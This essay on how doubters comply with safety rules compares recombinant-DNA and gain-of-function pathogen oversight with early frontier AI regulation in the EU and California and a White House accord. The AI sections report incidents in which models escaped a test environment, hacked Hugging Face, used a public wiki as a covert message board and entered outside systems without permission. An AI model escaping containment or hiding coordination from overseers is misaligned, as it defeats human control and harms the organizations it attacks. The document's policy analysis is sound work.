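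About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and to keep a few experiments off-limits. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without new rules. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that rough guesses about risk would become law, but both men were heavily outvoted.

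The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within three years. Infection specialists had concluded at a 1977 workshop that the weakened bacterium used in most laboratories was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and later tests supported that conclusion. By about 1982, nobody had fallen ill from the research, and NIH had exempted most experiments or left them to local committees.

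### Why the skeptics complied

The skeptics found it hard to dismiss the warning as ignorance, because it came from people who did the same work. Asilomar's organizers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The narrower agenda made agreement easier, but critics have complained ever since that scientists decided which questions the public could ask.

Institutions that NIH supports must follow the guidelines as a condition of funding, as NIH (2026) explains in a summary of proposed changes. Few university biologists could run a laboratory without NIH grants, so the threat of losing them gave the guidelines force. In the compliance condition, this possible loss made the penalty large even if NIH rarely imposed it.

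Scientists also feared that politicians would impose worse rules. The evening before the final vote at Asilomar, lawyers told the participants they could be sued if an experiment hurt someone. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the research at Harvard and MIT, and more than a dozen bills reached Congress over the next two years. None passed, partly because biologists could point to guidelines that were already working.

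Finally, a skeptic could expect the rules to change. An NIH advisory committee met several times a year to consider new evidence and proposals to loosen particular restrictions. Watson attacked the guidelines in print instead of defying them. In 1981 two members of the committee proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The committee refused but loosened the rules again. NIH is still revising them. Its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

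It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. Funding conditions cannot explain why researchers kept to the 1974 pause, since NIH had not yet written any. But that pause lasted only seven months, and few laboratories could do the work at the time. Keeping a whole profession within the rules for years was harder, and some researchers broke them.

| Institution | What happened | Consequence |
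|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco, 1977 | A team used material that NIH had not yet certified, then said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work | A Senate hearing, but no loss of grants |
| Harvard Medical School, 1977 | A laboratory worked without approved safety paperwork | NIH ordered the work to stop |
| University of California, San Diego, 1980 | A researcher worked with a virus that the guidelines did not yet allow, which he called a mix-up | He resigned |
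| University of California, Los Angeles, 1980 | A doctor tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval | He lost some of his grants and his post as head of a division |

The San Francisco team was racing rivals to copy the gene for insulin, so haste is a more likely explanation than disbelief. The Los Angeles case was the most serious, because it put patients at risk, and the clearest example of moving an activity abroad to escape a rule. Four cases is a small number for a growing field, but colleagues and journalists exposed several of them, and less visible breaches may never have been discovered.

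### The bird flu pause and the funding pause

In late 2011 a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, read two unpublished papers on experiments that had enabled a bird flu virus to spread through the air among mammals. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The board first advised the journals to withhold some details. In March 2012 it reversed itself, unanimously on a revised version of one paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the other.

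By then the lead researchers and 37 colleagues had announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work. Although they insisted that their research was safe and important, they acknowledged the intense public debate and wanted time to answer it. The pause lasted a year, and it covered signatories in several countries, which an American funding rule could not have done. They ended it in January 2013, after NIH had shown researchers draft rules for funding the work.

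The final rules, which NIH's parent department issued that February, required a project to meet seven criteria. Epstein thought the most important was that the new virus could also have arisen through natural evolution. Otherwise, the experiment might create the danger it was supposed to prepare people for. Doubters and believers could both accept that criterion because it tied the risk to a benefit that virologists themselves claimed.

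The government began the next pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a deadly flu strain and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus earlier that year. The White House stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or transmissible. It asked scientists already doing such work to halt voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). None of the accidents involved enhancing a pathogen, so a flu researcher could reasonably have complained of being restricted because of other people's mistakes.

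Scientists had already organized on both sides. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a credible, quantitative comparison of the risks, the benefits and safer ways to learn the same things. Scientists for Science, whose members included the lead researchers from both bird flu studies, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely, and that nobody could accurately weigh its benefits because the results were often unexpected. The two groups disagreed about the burden of proof as well as the danger. The point about unexpected results was fair, but if nobody can estimate the benefits, it is also hard to show that they justify a small chance of a pandemic.

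NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them, on influenza or MERS, had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Officials could grant exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. During the pause, the government held two international symposia and paid a contractor for the risk-benefit analysis that the Cambridge Working Group had wanted. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The analysis did not end the argument. *High Risk Research* (2026), the latest review by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found broad agreement that such research can be dangerous but no agreement on how far it had directly led to vaccines or treatments.

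### How the definition became the way around the rule

The 2017 rules that replaced the pause required extra review of a proposal only if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes the definition, under which the pathogen had to be both "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", and natural pathogens did not count as enhanced. A scientist who expected a modified virus to spread more easily but cause only mild disease could therefore honestly conclude that no review was necessary.

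By January 2023, HHS had received only three proposals for review, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The reviewers' recommendations did not bind the agency funding the work. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes GAO's conclusion that the policy's wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

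The number of projects that officials considered dangerous has changed greatly with the definition.

| Rule | Work it covered | Projects identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | 21, of which 10 received exceptions |
| 2017 framework | Work reasonably anticipated to involve an enhanced pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent | 3 in about five years |
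| 2025 executive order | Work on any infectious agent or toxin that could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | More than 40 suspended, and another 172 flagged |

These counts are not strictly comparable, because the first and last come from reviews of existing grants and the middle one from new proposals. Research interests also changed. But it's hard to believe that the amount of dangerous work fell by six-sevenths after 2017 and then rose more than tenfold.

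The best-known dispute over the definition concerned EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with partners in China. During the funding pause, NIH staff asked an internal committee whether the pause covered some of EcoHealth's proposed experiments. The committee decided that it did not, according to emails obtained by a campaign group and described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. NIH added a rule that EcoHealth had to stop and report if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, but EcoHealth disputed this. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

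EcoHealth had not hidden the original proposal, whatever it did later. Officials knew about the experiments and had ruled that the pause did not cover them. Work seems to have usually escaped review this way. Someone who had an interest in continuing the work read an ambiguous rule as not covering it, and an agency that had an interest in funding it agreed. Neither had to lie, although motivated reasoning could easily have influenced both.

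The terms were also ambiguous. Epstein notes that "gain-of-function" properly means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most such changes have nothing to do with pandemics. Researchers run experiments because they don't know what will happen, so two honest experts can disagree about what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to do. On the known evidence, sincere disagreement about scope, encouraged by self-interest, explains more of the missing reviews than deliberate concealment does. That conclusion is tentative because reviews under the 2017 rules were largely secret, as critics complained to Zimmer and Mueller (2022) of *The New York Times*.

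### From a policy both sides liked to a ban

In May 2024 the White House published clearer rules, due to take effect a year later. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave them an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he wanted more public information about the reviews. Scientists who worried about obstructing useful research were also largely optimistic. People who relied on a loophole would have had little reason to welcome a clearer definition, so the reaction is some evidence of good faith. Epstein found one serious gap in the new policy, which had dropped the criterion that the enhanced pathogen could arise naturally.

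The policy never took effect. It was due to start on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order giving his science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

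By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so few specialists consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic. NIH flagged twelve of the projects because they involved drug resistance or the ability to avoid detection. Treatment Action Group says most of them studied resistance that already exists. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers had judged safe.

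Supporters of a ban were unhappy too, because the 120 days ran out in September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical excuse for the delay.

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on July 20, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Work that only might have such an outcome goes to a new independent board. Previously, funding agencies made many of these decisions themselves. The board must publish its members' names and an annual report, which addresses some of the complaints about secrecy.

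The new definition has no list of pathogens, so scientists have to judge every project themselves. Before applying for money, they must state in writing whether their work is covered. The board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and a researcher or institution that commits a violation can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Suppose a scientist with $1 million a year in federal grants honestly answers "no", and there is a 10% chance that an auditor would disagree. If the board audits a quarter of such answers and always imposes the full $5 million penalty, the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $125,000. If the university receives $200 million a year, even a 1% chance that officials would extend a penalty to the whole institution adds $250,000. The government might well treat an honest mistake more leniently, but a cautious university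 could still discourage a harmless project because it is unclear whether the definition covers it.

Experts on both sides saw this problem. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who had applauded parts of the 2024 policy, thought the new one was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

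The suspensions continued after the policy appeared, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says they will last until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review board. The policy's deadlines for these steps fell in October and November, and universities have until January 2027 to create their own review committees. In the summer NIH still had 40 projects on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Some of the others studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using the pathogens directly.

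### Work that American grants do not pay for

A scientist who needs no federal money can largely ignore a rule that works through federal grants. In 2022 Boston University faced criticism over an experiment with the virus that causes COVID-19. University officials said the study fell outside the federal rules because the government had not funded it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. If they were right about the funding, the rules never applied to the study, so the university did not evade them.

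The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. A university that receives any federal life-science money must now check all its research and report dangerous projects to the government each year, even if a company or charity pays for them. The government can then see the work but cannot stop it under this policy. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. They are warned that refusing may affect their chances of funding later, but this matters little to a company that never intends to apply. According to a footnote in the policy, a complete ban would need a new law, and Congress had several relevant bills before it in 2025.

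In the 1970s, NIH also had no control over the first biotechnology companies. Many followed its guidelines anyway and later registered their work voluntarily. They wanted public acceptance, feared lawsuits, and could see that the rules were becoming less strict. A company today has less reason to comply voluntarily with a policy that only prohibits work.

American rules reach foreign laboratories through grants and partnerships. Under the 2026 policy, agencies may not fund life-science research in countries of concern, including China, and must check that laboratories elsewhere meet American standards. Withdrawing a grant ends American involvement, but also the inspections and reports that came with it. A laboratory with other funding can continue the work without them. The 2012 pause reached further because it relied on researchers' agreement, though it covered only one kind of flu research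 and applied only to those who chose to sign.

### What the scientists could expect in return

The gene-splicing rules were much easier to relax than the rules on dangerous pathogens, and not only because of who wrote them. The feared harm from gene splicing was mostly speculative, and researchers could test whether the altered bacteria survived outside a laboratory. An enhanced flu virus is unlikely to escape but could do enormous harm if it did. If the yearly risk of an accident were one in a thousand, there would still be a 99% chance of seeing none in ten years, so a decade without an accident would be weak evidence that the risk was lower than that. A virologist who doubts the danger therefore cannot expect experience to vindicate the work as quickly as it vindicated gene splicing.

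Even so, the government could have set clearer conditions for lifting the restrictions. The 1976 guidelines let a standing committee remove restrictions one at a time. The 2014 pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, so its end depended on officials finishing their work rather than on any finding about safety. The 2026 policy must be reviewed at least every four years, but it does not specify what evidence would end the ban and has no expiry clause.

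Researchers who impose a pause on themselves can also decide when to end it, as the bird flu researchers did in January 2013. Outside control takes that decision away from them but can still give scientists a say, which matters if fair procedure makes people more willing to obey. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that each of the earlier policies had taken years and involved many experts. Wolinetz (2024) called the resulting system arguably the most rigorous in the world. Unlike those policies, the 2025 suspensions began within weeks of an order that many researchers learned about when it was signed.

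By then, the COVID-19 pandemic had made both sides more suspicious. Some people believe that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, others think the evidence points to infected animals, and the argument has become a test of political loyalty. Many politicians stopped trusting virologists to judge their own work. Treatment Action Group blames "bad faith conspiracy theorizing" about the pandemic for blurring the meaning of gain-of-function research, and Gronvall told *Science* that the administration was treating scientists as the enemy. The government has provided little information to reassure either side. In 2023, GAO recommended that the health department define its terms and explain its reviews more openly, but the department had done neither by December 2025.

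This distrust matters because the 2026 policy depends on scientists being candid. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Reporting honestly may end the project, while failing to recognize the danger may lead to the loss of five years of funding. A scientist who expected a fair hearing would probably report the result, but one who thinks the officials are hostile has a reason to avoid any experiment that might produce a surprise, including those that would reveal a natural threat.

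## How doubters have behaved under the first AI rules

The first laws on frontier AI require developers to assess and report on their own models, so they depend on candor as heavily as the American policy on dangerous pathogens does. By December 2026 such laws were in force in the European Union and California, and six American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. The heads of these companies range from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who fears a catastrophe, to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who saw a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. Both signed the accord, which suggests that people don't accept only rules against dangers they believe in. The two companies facing the hardest questions from regulators have leaders who say they are worried.

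### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Every provider must document its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These risks include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), so a provider has to assess that danger even if it considers it imaginary.

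The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs this chapter promises to set out in writing how it will judge systemic risks, and to send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It also has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

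Companies are not fined for refusing to sign the code, but they must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, for instance through a *gap analysis* comparing their own measures with the code's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns such companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. The office promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and to treat those that needed time to carry out all of it as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

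### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral all signed the whole code. The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, as TechInformed noted. Nvidia, which releases AI models as well as making chips, is not on the Commission's list either.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Commission's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted in Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). He argued that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back AI development in Europe, but he did not argue that the danger was imaginary.

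Other evidence also suggests that disbelief was not Meta's main reason. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the company joined other developers in promising to define intolerable levels of risk and keep their models below them. In February 2025 it published a plan for handling models that might help people carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. Less than two weeks after the refusal, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". But Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, puts the risk of catastrophe close to zero, and the company's plan did not cover loss of control.

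Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, so a legal objection to the copyright rules doesn't by itself explain its refusal. It probably had practical reasons to avoid the safety chapter too. Meta had built its AI strategy on models that anyone could download, and a developer can't easily monitor or recall a model once other people have copies. Its refusal seems to reflect doubt about the remedy and concern about cost more than disbelief in the hazard.

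Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter of the code. It said that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) and complained that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, so xAI accepted the rules against a hazard he believes in and rejected the rest. Its signature was evidence of what Musk believes, but a poor guide to how carefully his company worked. Earlier that month, xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish, and it did not produce one until August.

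### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model in the EU, and impose the fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover described earlier. It can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering changes, the Commission normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This approach is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

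The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24. More than 30 providers received one, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. Cornelißen reports that most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission had promised roughly this treatment for companies outside the code, although a company can refuse to sign and still talk to officials. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the recipients (*L'UE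 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta received one, or whether it has answered less fully than the signatories.

The Commission has put its most visible pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed everything. During the summer, the two companies' AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent the companies questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this as the first real test of the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, adds that the office had found that the documents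 the companies volunteered were insufficient.

By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open as early as December.

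The companies may have a good legal defense. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. A company that sincerely fears AI may well use that argument in court too, since it has as much to lose from a fine of 3% of turnover as a company that doubts the danger.

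### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Companies' positions on it did not follow their leaders' beliefs about the hazard. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should write such rules, although Sam Altman had been warning about superintelligence since 2015. Google and Meta also opposed it. Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening.

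Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them, but he also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He accepted that there might be a hazard but disagreed with the remedy. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report shaped SB 53, which he signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026.

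| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
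| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Large developers must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law, explains that the law lets companies choose their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy.

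SB 53 has already served as a model for New York and Illinois. New York's version, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but SB 53 was still in force a year later.

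### The allegation against OpenAI

SB 53 lists topics that a company's safety framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would assign the model to one of three risk tiers, each requiring particular safeguards. The safety chapter of the EU code names the same four dangers, so OpenAI probably wrote the document with both laws in mind.

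In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. For *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) checked what OpenAI had published about its releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the documents assigned a risk tier in any of the four categories.

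OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level in that policy. It described the newer document as explaining how its practices match legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy does not assess loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's own agents had just brought to wide attention.

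The answer may depend on details that outsiders can't see, because OpenAI could have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. But the law also requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. In February, the Midas Project made a similar accusation about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguously worded. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, so it has little financial reason to hurry.

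The case also shows a weakness in the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. A company that fears loss of control may promise a detailed assessment and break the law by skipping it, while a company that thinks the danger is silly can make a vague promise and keep it. A count of violations could therefore make believers look worse than doubters even if the believers did more to reduce the risk.

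### The intrusion that California did not count

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, exploited security flaws to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident closely resembled what SB 53's supporters had warned about, but Pho reports that the state said it fell below the law's reporting threshold.

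SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth, which is closest to the attack on Hugging Face, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring or control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials evidently did not think the attack qualified.

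SB 1047 might well have covered it. That bill included cases where a model acted on its own, or a company's controls critically failed, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original. Doubters can tolerate the narrower definition more easily because they will rarely have to report anything. But if a regulator hears about a loss of control only after someone is hurt, it loses most of the early warning that might have justified waiting.

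The EU's AI Act set a reporting deadline for a related event. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the agents for weeks. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

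Other companies have had similar problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident during testing. So Meta, after rejecting Europe's code, still volunteered information that embarrassed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If that report is right, they believed in the hazard in general but discounted it when their own staff described it, much as Didion's managers did with smoke.

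### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) with six company leaders: Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the European code, did not sign the accord. Nvidia and Meta signed only the accord.

The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models. The people who train and run a model would monitor its abilities and behavior, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and make sure it does not break into systems unexpectedly. An internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor would check them again, and a committee of independent board members would oversee the arrangement. According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted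 that lawmakers might eventually make these measures law, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

Anyone can support the accord without believing that AI might end the world. The agents' break-ins had already happened, so nobody had to accept a forecast to promise to prevent more of them. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both praised the accord for opposite reasons, as one would expect of an incompletely theorized agreement.

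The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they set. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the same date, which is a weaker promise than the others. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

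### Why a doubter would sign

Complying with the accord costs Nvidia little. The company earns most of its money from chips and trains few models that could plausibly count as frontier models, so it has less to monitor and audit than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Breaking the accord carries no fine. In the compliance condition, both the cost of complying and the expected penalty are close to zero, so even a small benefit makes signing worthwhile.

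Huang described one such benefit at the signing, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". Zuckerberg also spoke of building public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that thinks its customers' fears are unfounded still loses money if they stop buying. This motive should produce visible safeguards, but it gives a company less reason to look for dangers that outsiders wouldn't notice.

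Fear of a stricter law is another possible motive. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, and companies that had agreed to police themselves could argue that Congress need not act. That argument became more useful in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. The administration and the companies announced their deadlines a month later. The timing fits this motive, but officials would have needed to set some dates anyway.

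The president could also pressure the companies directly. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its most advanced chips to China, and the other signatories want federal contracts or friendly regulators. No public evidence shows that Trump threatened anyone, and he may not have had to. He had called fear of AI a hoax, so a doubter could sign at his request without seeming to give in to the people warning about it.

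Each of these motives would have led Nvidia to sign, so its signature doesn't show which of them mattered. Huang's response if an auditor recommends something expensive would be more informative.

Voluntary pledges have a mixed record. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from seven companies in July and eight more, including Nvidia, in September. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). An executive order that October required developers to report safety test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures matched the commitments. The average score was 53% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights. Some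 companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where secrecy can be sensible.

It is too early to say whether the accord will do better, because its first deadlines had not arrived by early December. The auditors' independence will matter more than the date the companies hire them. Auditors who depend on a company for fees and access may be reluctant to report that its leaders are not looking very hard for the hazard.

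### Cooperation between governments

Governments have made fewer commitments than companies. On September 14, the day Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a conspiracy, Altman called on the US government to help coordinate a treaty with China to slow AI development. Trump's administration had already turned down weaker forms of cooperation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI that China signed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

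China has presented itself as the more cooperative power. It issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A Chinese standards committee has included loss of control among the risks developers should manage, and 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. But China's international proposals emphasize giving developing countries access to AI, which would also help Chinese companies find customers, and they would not limit how capable China's models can become.

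The two governments describe the danger very differently, but neither has accepted an international limit on its own developers. A government that believes in the hazard can be caught in Barrett's prisoner's dilemma as easily as one that doesn't.

Other governments are trying to change this. Uuk reports that the EU is pressing for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes that the midterm elections have weakened Trump's resistance. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Neither has yet produced a rule that a doubting government would have to obey.

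### Declared belief and observed conduct

The table compares what each party has said about catastrophic AI risk with what it has done.

| Party | Declared view of the risk | Conduct so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Serious and possibly near | Gave SB 1047 qualified support; signed the whole EU code and the accord; its models entered outside systems without permission |
| OpenAI | Serious | Opposed SB 1047; signed the whole code and the accord; its agents hacked Hugging Face; denies breaking SB 53 |
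| Google | Serious, according to the head of its AI laboratory, who signed a 2023 statement on extinction | Opposed SB 1047; signed the whole code and the accord |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Serious, according to Musk | Musk supported SB 1047; signed only the code's safety chapter; released a model without a safety report; signed the accord |
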